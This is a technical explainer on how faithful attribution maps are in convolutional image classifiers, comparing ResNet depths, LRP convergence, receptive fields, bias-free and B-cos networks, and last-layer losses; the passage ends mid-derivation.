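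Hesse and colleagues did not test FORGrad, but its effect on the IDSDS score can be roughly predicted. IDSDS sums attributions over patches of 56×56 pixels, so positive and negative values that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel out. For a map that keeps its signs, such as Integrated Gradients, filtering the finest noise out of the finished map should hardly affect the score. A saliency map has no signs, so its noise adds up instead of cancelling, and filtering the gradient before the signs are removed could noticeably improve the score.

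## Are deeper networks harder to explain?

A network can become much deeper without extra pooling or striding. For example, ResNet-152 shrinks its grid at the same points as ResNet-50 but has three times as many layers of learned weights. The extra layers make it more accurate, but they also add computation between the pixels and the class score, and an attribution map has to summarize all of it in one image. Deletion tests suggest that maps get worse as networks get deeper, though the reason is unclear.

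### Scores fall as networks grow

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* compares ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Hesse and colleagues suspected that networks with more parameters would be harder to explain, and found that attribution quality, measured by IDSDS, fell as depth increased. VGG networks showed the same trend. Almost all attribution methods also scored lower on a wide ResNet-50, which has the same number of layers as the standard version but twice as many channels in the middle of each block. The paper shows these results only in plots, so the exact size of each change is unclear.

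The networks differ in other ways too. The table gives their accuracy after the fine-tuning that the test requires:

| Network | Blocks | Convolutions per block | Accuracy, intact images | Accuracy, most damaging patch missing | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 2 | 70.55% | 43.42% | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 3 | 76.92% | 53.97% | 23.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 3 | 77.90% | 55.90% | 22.0 |
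| ResNet-152 | 50 | 3 | 78.78% | 57.52% | 21.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 16 | 3 | 78.47% | 57.68% | 20.8 |
| VGG-16 | none | – | 72.07% | 46.31% | 25.8 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ in block type and width as well as depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. ResNet-18's blocks have two 3×3 convolutions, while those of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions. ResNet-18 also ends in 512 feature maps instead of 2,048. Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 isolates depth better, because ResNet-101 only adds 17 blocks of the same type, all on the 14×14 grid.

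Accuracy also rises with depth, and more accurate networks may use more parts of the image. The deeper ResNets in the table lose less accuracy when the most damaging patch is missing, which fits this idea. If each patch matters less, the 16 drops in the logit are smaller and their order is more arbitrary, so IDSDS could fall even if the maps were just as good. This can't be the whole explanation, because one network designed to be explainable loses only 13.2 points of accuracy and has by far the highest IDSDS, at 0.797.

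The number of parameters doesn't explain the scores either. VGG-16 has 138 million and ResNet-50 has about 26 million, yet most methods score higher on VGG-16. Adding depth also seems to lower the scores more than adding width. ResNet-152 and the wide ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate, but Hesse and colleagues found that increasing accuracy by adding depth lowered IDSDS more than increasing it by adding width.

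Hesse and colleagues tested one pre-trained network at each depth. They compared five random seeds, but only for fine-tuning ResNet-50, so it isn't known how much IDSDS would vary between networks trained from scratch. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall trend, which is consistent across four ResNets and several VGGs, but it could explain a small gap, such as one between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

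### Shattered gradients

One possible cause is that the gradient of a deep network changes too quickly as the input changes. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, but does so in a hundred tiny zigzags, with equally long upward and downward stretches that have slopes of 5 and −3. The average slope is 1, but the gradient at any one point is either 5 or −3, so it poorly predicts the effect of a larger change in the input.

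Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the gradients of untrained plain ReLU networks look more like white noise when the networks are deeper. Their networks had one number as input, one number as output and 200 units in each hidden layer, and they computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one input gives no information about the next. The gradients of a 50-layer network with residual connections fell between these two cases, while those of a plain 50-layer network were indistinguishable from white noise.

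The mathematics rests on counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every ReLU along it is active. In a network with random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the units in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. Half of the units that are active for one input are then active for the other as well, so after L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

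$$R_{\text{plain}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^L$$

A residual connection adds a route around each block that is open for every input. The route through the block is open for both inputs only half as often as for one. The two routes contribute equally, so the correlation falls by a factor of (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = ¾ per block:

$$R_{\text{residual}} = \Big(\frac{3}{4}\Big)^L$$

Batch normalisation slows the decay much further. The signal on the residual path grows as each block adds to it, but batch normalisation rescales what enters the next block's convolutions to a standard size. Later blocks therefore change the growing sum by a smaller and smaller proportion, and more of the gradient takes the bypass. For deep networks the correlation becomes approximately

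$$R_{\text{residual, normalised}} \approx \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}$$

where β is a factor that scales each block's output before the addition. In an ordinary ResNet, β is 1. The formulas give these correlations for the numbers of blocks in the four ResNets:

| Blocks | Plain | Residual | Residual with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (ResNet-18) | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 16 (ResNet-50) | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
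| 33 (ResNet-101) | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00008 | 0.17 |
| 50 (ResNet-152) | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000006 | 0.14 |

These values are rough because the theory describes fully connected networks with one layer per block. But Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks with up to 50 layers when they compared the gradients for 256 CIFAR-10 photographs at a time. As the plain networks got deeper, groups of photographs with similar gradients disappeared. In the residual networks, which used a β of 0.1, these groups were still visible at 50 layers.

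The theory has two limits. It describes networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, but they don't measure by how much. The formulas also apply to a typical pair of inputs, which could be two unrelated photographs. Inputs that are close together are compared only in the experiment where the network's input is a single number.

### Does shattering explain the fall in IDSDS?

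IDSDS and the predicted correlation both fall from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, so the direction fits. Deleting a patch of 56×56 pixels changes an image a lot, and a gradient that holds only in a tiny neighbourhood will predict the effect badly. Integrated Gradients should be less affected because it averages the gradient over a whole path, as it would in the zigzag example, and it does score higher than Input×Gradient on ResNet-50.

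Grad-CAM is harder to fit into this account. In a ResNet, its gradient passes only through average pooling and one fully connected layer, so it is the same for every image and can't shatter. Across the networks that Hesse and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to do best on those with high scores, while Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline tended to do best on those with low scores. If shattering were the main problem, Grad-CAM should have gained an advantage over Integrated Gradients on the low-scoring networks, which are the hardest to explain. Hesse and colleagues suggest that explaining the last layer is enough for a simple network, but that a complex one requires a method that takes all the layers into account.

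SmoothGrad's results are also evidence against the shattering explanation. If rapid changes in the gradient were the main problem, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image should help, but it lowers IDSDS on ResNet-50. This result may not be decisive, because the noise could push the images too far from real photographs. Still, shattering probably explains only part of the fall, and only for methods that send a gradient through the whole network.

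### Why does VGG-16 score above ResNet-50?

VGG-16 has no residual connections, and 15 of its 16 layers end in a ReLU. For 15 layers, the formula for plain networks gives a correlation of about 0.00003, compared with 0.25 for ResNet-50. Most methods score higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although on this theory alone VGG-16 should be much harder to explain.

The formula probably exaggerates shattering in VGG-16, because VGG-16 has no batch normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their assumption about active units holds on average in networks with batch normalisation. Without it, the units of a plain network respond more and more alike with depth, until most in the 50th layer are active for either every input or none. A unit that is always active behaves like a linear one, so it doesn't make the gradient jump. Batch normalisation therefore breaks up the gradient of a plain network,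 although it preserves that of a residual one.

These observations also come from untrained networks, so they only make it plausible that the trained VGG-16 has a steadier gradient than the formula predicts. In Hesse and colleagues' tests, removing batch normalisation raised ResNet-50's scores as well, which suggests normalisation harms attribution in some way the shattering theory doesn't cover.

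VGG-16 is also much shallower than ResNet-50 and about five percentage points less accurate, and within the ResNet family, shallower and less accurate networks tend to have higher IDSDS. The comparison therefore can't establish whether residual connections help or harm explanations. That would require two networks with the same depth, the same normalisation and similar accuracy, only one of which had residual connections.

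### Backpropagation rules that lose the class

Depth causes a more clear-cut failure in methods that replace the gradient with a rule of their own. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of such methods. It starts with the class score as the "relevance" of the output and hands it back layer by layer. One common version, the z⁺ rule, divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones:

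$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{jk}h_k]^+}\; r_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the value of input i, $w_{ji}$ is the weight connecting it to unit j, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Going back through one layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, which decide between the classes, can then change only the map's overall brightness, and software removes this difference when it rescales the map.

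Take a matrix that passes on 60% of each unit's relevance directly and 40% crosswise, and suppose that the "cat" score starts with all its relevance on the left and the "dog" score with all of it on the right:

| Layers passed | Cat: left, right | Dog: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.5008, 0.4992 | 0.4992, 0.5008 |

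After four layers the two maps are almost identical. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the 40% that crosses from right to left had a minus sign, the cat and dog vectors would stay at right angles however many layers they passed through. An ordinary gradient has both positive and negative entries, so it doesn't converge this way.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by replacing the relevance at the output with pairs of random vectors and passing them back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 200 images. If the later layers mattered, the maps should have differed. With nearly all the modified rules, their cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The z⁺ rule made the maps practically identical even in a six-layer network. Maps for the correct class and for a random class were also almost the same, with a structural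 similarity (SSIM) close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that don't converge.

DeepLift was the only modified method that passed, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLift converged too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It applies a ReLU to the gradient, so it is no longer a chain of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the guided backpropagation code that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The bug kept the maps identical even when early layers were randomised, so the original randomisation test made the method look even less sensitive than it is.

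Some researchers use a gradient-like rule for the fully connected layers and a modified rule only for the convolutions. This partial fix works better in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50. In VGG-16, it lets the three fully connected layers brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but not change the details inside a region. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its average pooling sends the same gradient to every position. A few 3×3 convolutions on the 7×7 grid then mix all the positions together, so the fix doesn't solve the problem there.

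Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because most ImageNet photographs show a single kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as showing what input information the network used rather than giving each input a score. That would make them useful for some purposes, such as finding spurious correlations, but not for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

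None of this explains why IDSDS falls with depth. The methods that Hesse and colleagues tested on ResNets use ordinary gradients, averages of gradients, the activations of one layer, or only the inputs and outputs, and Sixt and colleagues show that such methods don't converge.

### Reading the map at a different layer

A method can explain a deep network's output in terms of the activations at an intermediate layer rather than the pixels, treating the earlier layers as preprocessing. Grad-CAM normally does this at the last convolutional layer, but Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient can do it too. Rao and colleagues applied various methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of seven networks: VGG-11, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, a wide ResNet, ResNeXt (a ResNet whose convolutions work in parallel groups) and GoogLeNet.

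They used three tests in which four photographs form a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels. Each network saw only photographs that it classified with at least 99% confidence on their own. In the Grid Pointing Game, the four photographs show different classes, and the score for one class is the share of positive attribution A⁺ that falls in its own quarter:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

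A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. This tests localisation, so it can penalise a faithful map. For example, if two of the photographs show similar dogs, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's class.

DiFull, which gives each photograph a separate head, removes this doubt. Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners of the grid to test whether a method just highlights everything that resembles the class. In DiPart, each photograph also has its own head, but the convolutions run over the whole grid, so information can leak across the borders.

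At the input, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and the saliency map did badly in the Grid Pointing Game, with positive attribution almost as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient improved steadily towards the final layer, where they were about as good as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was poor except near the final layer. The pattern was the same in all seven networks, shallow and deep. The scores appear only in plots.

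The agreement at the final layer is not very surprising, at least for the ResNets, because Input×Gradient at that layer is the same calculation as HiResCAM, which matches Grad-CAM when the head is average pooling followed by a linear layer. Integrated Gradients also gives the same result if its baseline is all-zero feature maps. The plain gradient does much worse at that layer because it has the same value at every position, so its saliency map is uniform and scores 0.25 for every image.

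On DiFull, the gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM did worse than in the Grid Pointing Game because it marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. The cause is again its single weight for each feature map, which can't be right for all four photographs when they have separate heads.

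LRP localised well at all layers, which seems to contradict Sixt and colleagues. However, Rao and colleagues used a version of LRP that applies a gradient-like rule to the fully connected layers, so the rough position of the highlight can come from the end of the network even if the details come from the early layers. The test checks only which quarter the highlight is in, not its details. Rao and colleagues similarly conclude that LRP does well because it preserves the signs of the attributions at the final layer and neglects negative contributions in earlier layers. They also show how to add a layer that makes LRP place nearly all its relevance on the disconnected photographs without changing any of the network's outputs.

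### Blurring the map back into agreement

The poor results at the input may be partly a matter of scale. In a ReLU network, the Input×Gradient values of all the pixels add up to the class score, apart from the part due to biases. The sum over a region can therefore be informative even when the values of single pixels look like noise. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps at the input and checked whether they succeeded and failed on the same images as Grad-CAM at the final layer. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores:

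| Size of the blur filter | Integrated Gradients, VGG-19 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet-152 | Input×Gradient, VGG-19 | Input×Gradient, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 33 pixels | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 pixels | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 pixels | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 pixels | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Blurring helped a lot on VGG-19. With the largest filter, Integrated Gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the whole network. On ResNet-152, blurring helped Integrated Gradients less and Input×Gradient hardly at all.

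Blurring Input×Gradient brought no systematic improvement on ResNet-152 or on the much shallower ResNet-18, so greater depth does not seem to be the cause. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation and tested a VGG-19 that included it. Blurring brought no systematic improvement there either. They think that batch normalisation, by centring values around zero, effectively randomises the sign of each input to the next layer. Whether a feature counts for or against the class then depends on the constants that the normalisation adds, which Input×Gradient leaves out. Because the test kept VGG-19's depth the same, it is good evidence that normalisation can cause a failure that looks like an effect of depth.

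### What one cell of the last layer covers

The final layer gives the best localisation, but at the cost of detail. ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, and the features in each depend on pixels far outside its 32×32-pixel square. The width of the receptive field follows from the filter sizes k and the strides s:

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

On the 14×14 grid, one step corresponds to 16 pixels, so each 3×3 convolution widens the field by 2×16 = 32 pixels. ResNet-101's 17 extra blocks add 17×32 = 544 pixels. The table applies the formula to the common versions of these networks, at the layer where people usually compute Grad-CAM:

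| Network | Width of a cell | Width of its receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels |
| ResNet-18 | 32 pixels | 435 pixels |
| ResNet-50 | 32 pixels | 427 pixels |
| ResNet-101 | 32 pixels | 971 pixels |
| ResNet-152 | 32 pixels | 1,451 pixels |

The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so most cells of a ResNet can respond to every pixel in it. But pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field matter far more than those at its edge, because more paths lead from them to the cell. With three successive filters of width 3, the seven pixels in the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) established this and showed that the effective receptive field, the part with a noticeable influence, is only a fraction of the theoretical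 one. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) cites a rule that the effective field's width grows in proportion to the size of the filters but only with the square root of the number of layers.

Measurements also show that extra depth widens the effective receptive field only slowly. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured how much each pixel of a 1,024×1,024 image contributed to the centre of the last layer. For ResNet-101, 20% of the total contribution came from a central square 103 pixels wide, and 99% came from a square about 495 pixels wide (23.4% of the image). For the deeper ResNet-152, the 20% square was barely wider, at about 107 pixels (1.1% of the image), but the 99% square grew to about 601 pixels (34.4%) because the weakly contributing outer part of the field expanded.

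Even the effective field is much wider than a cell. If the central 103×103 pixels of ResNet-101's field account for 20% of the influence, the cell's own 32×32 pixels account for only about 2%, or slightly more because influence peaks in the middle. These figures are averages over many images, and a particular feature may depend on a much smaller area. Still, a bright cell in a Grad-CAM map is weak evidence that the network used the pixels directly beneath it rather than neighboring pixels.

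Enlarging the map hides how coarse it is. Software usually uses bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells and turns a single bright cell into a smooth spot up to 64 pixels wide. The spot's smooth edges come from the interpolation, not the network. Rao and colleagues found that this step alone makes otherwise perfect maps leak slightly into the disconnected photographs.

The enlarged map can also be slightly out of place. In the common PyTorch version of ResNet-50, the padding centres the receptive fields on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. The enlarged map centres the corresponding cells on about pixels 16, 48, 80 and so on up to 208, so the highlight sits about 16 pixels too far down and to the right. VGG-16 doesn't have this problem because its 2×2 pooling windows keep the receptive fields centred where the enlarged map places the cells.

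Earlier layers have smaller cells and narrower receptive fields. On ResNet-50's 14×14 grid, the cells are half as wide as in the final layer. But Grad-CAM is no longer provably exact at earlier layers, and Rao and colleagues' results suggest that its localisation worsens quickly. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients are safer there because they keep each position's gradient separate, though they too become noisier towards the input.

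Receptive fields may also help explain why VGG-16 scores above ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM. VGG-16's cells are half as wide as ResNet-50's, and their receptive fields are less than half as wide, so deleting a patch affects fewer distant cells. But receptive fields can't explain why IDSDS drops from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. Both networks have sixteen 3×3 convolutions after the first pooling layer, and ResNet-18 has the slightly larger theoretical field.

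## Can a convolutional network be built or trained to give explanations of higher fidelity?

Shallower networks tend to have more faithful attribution maps, but they are less accurate. Some other changes to a standard network raise IDSDS with a much smaller loss of accuracy. A few researchers have designed networks whose explanations come directly from the computation. Others keep the architecture and change only how the network is trained.

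### Removing batch normalisation and biases

Most networks add constants, called biases, to the outputs of their layers. In a ResNet-50, batch normalisation supplies nearly all of them. In a finished network it turns each value z into

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,z + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from training, and γ and β are learned constants. The term in brackets is the bias. It is the same for every image, so no pixel is responsible for it, yet it affects which ReLUs are active.

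*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* reports that removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-50 raised IDSDS for every method it examines. When Hesse and colleagues also removed the remaining biases, IDSDS rose again for almost every method. Before the fine-tuning that IDSDS requires, accuracy was 76.12% for the original model, 75.81% without batch normalisation, and 73.51% without biases as well. Both changes also raised IDSDS for almost all methods on VGG-16. The paper shows the sizes of the gains only in plots.

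The benefit of removing biases is easiest to see with Input×Gradient. Suppose a score is ReLU(2x − 3) and x is 2. The score is 1 and the gradient is 2, so Input×Gradient gives x an attribution of 4. This exceeds the score by 3 because the attribution leaves out the bias of −3.

Without biases this can't happen. A convolution then only multiplies and adds up its inputs, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. The same is true of ReLU, max pooling, average pooling, residual addition and the final fully connected layer. The whole network f therefore scales with its input:

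$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha \geq 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the Input×Gradient map, so the map adds up exactly to the class score. The gradient is also the same at αx as at x, so it is constant along the straight line from a zero baseline to the image. Integrated Gradients with that baseline therefore gives the same map as Input×Gradient, which needs one gradient computation instead of dozens. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the two methods have very different IDSDS values.

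The same property limits what the network can compute. If a photograph fades halfway towards the average colour, every logit halves and the predicted class stays the same. A network with biases can treat faint patterns differently from strong ones, for example by ignoring the faint ones. Losing this ability may explain some of the lost accuracy.

An exact total doesn't guarantee that each input gets the right share. Take the bias-free score ReLU(5a − 4b) + 2c, with all three inputs equal to 1:

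| Input | Input×Gradient | Drop in score when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 |
| b | −4 | −4 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | – |

The attributions add up to the score of 3, but they rank a above c, and deletion reverses that order. Deleting a makes the ReLU output zero, so b no longer lowers the score.

The derivation covers only Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, so it also can't explain why removing batch normalisation helped every method. Hesse and colleagues suggest that normalisation may be harmful, and Rao and colleagues similarly suspect that it scrambles the signs of attributions. The test may also have become easier, because patches are easier to rank when they differ more in importance. After fine-tuning, removing the patch that matters most lowers accuracy by 25.8 points in the network without batch normalisation, compared with 23.0 in the ordinary ResNet-50.

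### BagNet-33 adds up small windows

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet-33 resembles ResNet-50 but has 1×1 convolutions in most of the places where ResNet-50 has 3×3 ones. As a result, each position in its last feature maps depends on a window of only 33×33 pixels. The network computes class scores for each window separately and averages them over all Z windows:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{Z} s_c(\text{window}_j)$$

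BagNet-33 computes a class score for each 33×33-pixel window of a photograph and averages these scores, so the explanation is a map of the window scores. A high score at one position must come from the pixels in that window. ResNet-50's class score is also an average over positions, but the score at each position can depend on almost the whole photograph.

BagNet-33's IDSDS is 0.797, while the best method on an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 0.255. Part of this lead follows from the way the test works. Suppose that no window crossed a border between the 16 patches that IDSDS deletes, and that each patch contained n windows. Deleting patch m would replace the score of each window in it with $s_0$, the score of a blank window. The class score would drop by

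$$\frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_{j \in m} s_c(\text{window}_j) - n s_0\Big)$$

The map's total for the patch is the same expression without $n s_0$. Since $n s_0$ is the same for every patch, the map would always rank the patches correctly and IDSDS would be exactly 1, even for an untrained network.

In a real BagNet, many windows cross the patch borders. The patches are 56 pixels wide, so only about a quarter of the windows fit inside a single patch. When a deletion blanks part of a window, the network's output can change in ways that the original window score doesn't predict, which helps explain why the result is 0.797 and not 1.

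Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single-deletion tests assume a simplified model in which each feature acts independently. BagNet-33 comes close to being such a model, so its score is partly due to how well its design matches the test's assumption. The score still reflects real fidelity, because the network adds up the contributions of its windows and the map shows those contributions.

Other networks can also score high on this test. Deleting each of the 16 patches in turn and using the resulting drops as the map would give an IDSDS of 1 on any network. On ResNet-50, however, that map might not predict the effect of deleting two patches together, as in the earlier example of a dog classifier that needs only one ear. BagNet-33's map should predict such combined effects much better, because the network's windows hardly interact. A test that deletes several patches at once would therefore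 show BagNet-33's advantage more fairly.

BagNet-33's design makes it less accurate than ResNet-50 (64.21% against 76.12%). It can recognise an eye or a patch of fur, but it can't detect whether distant parts are arranged correctly.

### B-cos networks align their weights with the image

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele kept the large receptive fields and changed the basic operation of the network instead. In *B-cos Networks* (2022), they replaced the weighted sum in every layer with

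$$f(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^T x$$

Here x is the input to the unit, ŵ is its weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B suppresses the output when the weights match the input poorly. For an input of length 10, the outputs are:

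| Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A B-cos unit can produce a large output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns that matter for the task. *B-cos Networks* reports that the parameter B gives fine control over this alignment, and that a plain network of B-cos layers, with no ReLU or batch normalisation, reached competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10.

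For a given image, each cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

$$y(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The row of W(x) for a class, multiplied element by element by the image, gives each pixel's contribution to that class's logit. The contributions add up exactly to the logit because there are no biases. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, point out that a ReLU network has almost the same form, y = W(x)x + b(x), in which W(x) is the gradient and b(x) collects the effects of the biases. Even without biases, though, the gradient of an ordinary network is hard to interpret. Alignment makes the rows of W(x) look like recognisable parts of the object.

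B-cos networks also encode each colour value twice, as r and 1 − r for red and likewise for green and blue, so that software can draw the explanation in colour. As a side effect, a black pixel can receive attribution, because three of its six channels are 1 even though its ordinary colour values are zero.

A B-cos ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 75.88%, almost the same as the standard network, and an IDSDS of 0.314. That IDSDS is better than 0.255 but may seem low for a map that adds up exactly. The reason is that W(x) describes the calculation for one image, and deleting a patch changes W(x) as well as x.

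Removing an input from a unit with B = 2 can lower the output by more than that input contributed. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction. The output is 5, the sum of contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero reduces the cosine between input and weights from 1 to 0.6, and the output falls to 1.08. That is a drop of 3.92, although the second input contributed only 3.2. In a network with dozens of layers, such changes can accumulate and alter the order of the patches.

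Arya and colleagues describe B-cos explanations as faithful by design, which is true in that each map is an exact account of the multiplications for one image. But the map doesn't necessarily predict how the output would change if the image were different, which is what deletion tests measure.

### Converting a network that already exists

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya and colleagues convert trained networks instead, which they call B-cosification. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. Only its first layer has to change, to accept the six colour channels. After the usual normalisation, the three extra channels are the negatives of the original three, so the researchers give each original channel half its old weight and each extra channel minus half the old weight of its original, which leaves the outputs unchanged.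 They then set B to 2 and all biases to zero, and fine-tune the network for up to 90 epochs, or passes through the training set.

To find out how much the biases matter, they converted a ResNet-18 with and without them and measured localisation in the Grid Pointing Game:

| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| Converted, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |
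| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |

Removing the biases nearly doubled localisation without reducing accuracy, whereas in Hesse and colleagues' experiment it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.3 points. The two experiments differ in the network, the layers and the training, so it isn't clear which difference explains why accuracy fell in only one of them.

Conversion also worked on larger networks:

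| Network | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0× |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0× |

(The speed-up is how much sooner the converted network matched the accuracy of the one trained from scratch.)

The converted networks were sometimes more accurate than the originals, but they also had extra training. In Hesse and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning alone raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.8 points, so a gain of 0.4 points after conversion may come from the extra training. Conversion lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when it started from the newer ResNet-50 weights, which come from longer training with more varied images.

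As with Herdt and colleagues' surrogate, the maps explain only the converted network, so that is the one to deploy. Arya and colleagues measured an improvement in localisation. Because their maps are exact sums, this improvement suggests that the converted network draws its positive evidence from the right photograph, but it doesn't establish a higher IDSDS.

### The loss used for the last layer

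Two networks that differ only in their final layer can also give very different maps. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze all the earlier layers of a trained network and trained a new final layer with each of two losses. One was cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which applies softmax and rewards a high probability for the correct class. The other was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

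They suspected cross-entropy because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector Δw to every class's weights raises all the logits for an image by the same amount δ, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{y_c + \delta}}{\sum_k e^{y_k + \delta}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

The probabilities don't change, but the maps can change completely. Suppose an image contains an ear and some grass, each as a feature with value 1:

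| Weights | Dog: ear, grass | Cat: ear, grass | Dog logit minus cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| After adding 5 to each grass weight | 3, 5 | 1, 5 | 2 |

Both versions give "dog" the same probability, but a map of the dog logit highlights only the ear in the original and mostly the grass in the other. Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent layers and used LRP to explain the same class with each. The explanations scored 65.7% in the Grid Pointing Game for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

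Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom, because raising every logit makes the network answer "yes" to the wrong classes too. A feature such as grass, which occurs with many classes, is then a poor reason to answer "yes" to any one of them. With ResNet-50 backbones trained on labelled images, the new loss improved localisation for every method in the comparison:

| Map | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
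|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |
| LRP | 9% | 32% |
| Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Input×Gradient | 10% | 18% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, its own map | 15% | 87% |

Accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary ResNet-50 (75.5% and 75.6%) and rose from 72.4% to 73.7% for the B-cos version. The last row of the table is striking because the B-cos map adds up exactly to the logit under either loss, but with cross-entropy the logit carried little information about the class.

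The algebra shows that cross-entropy permits a misleading last layer, but not that training produces one. For each image, the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights of all the classes sum to zero:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,a = 0$$

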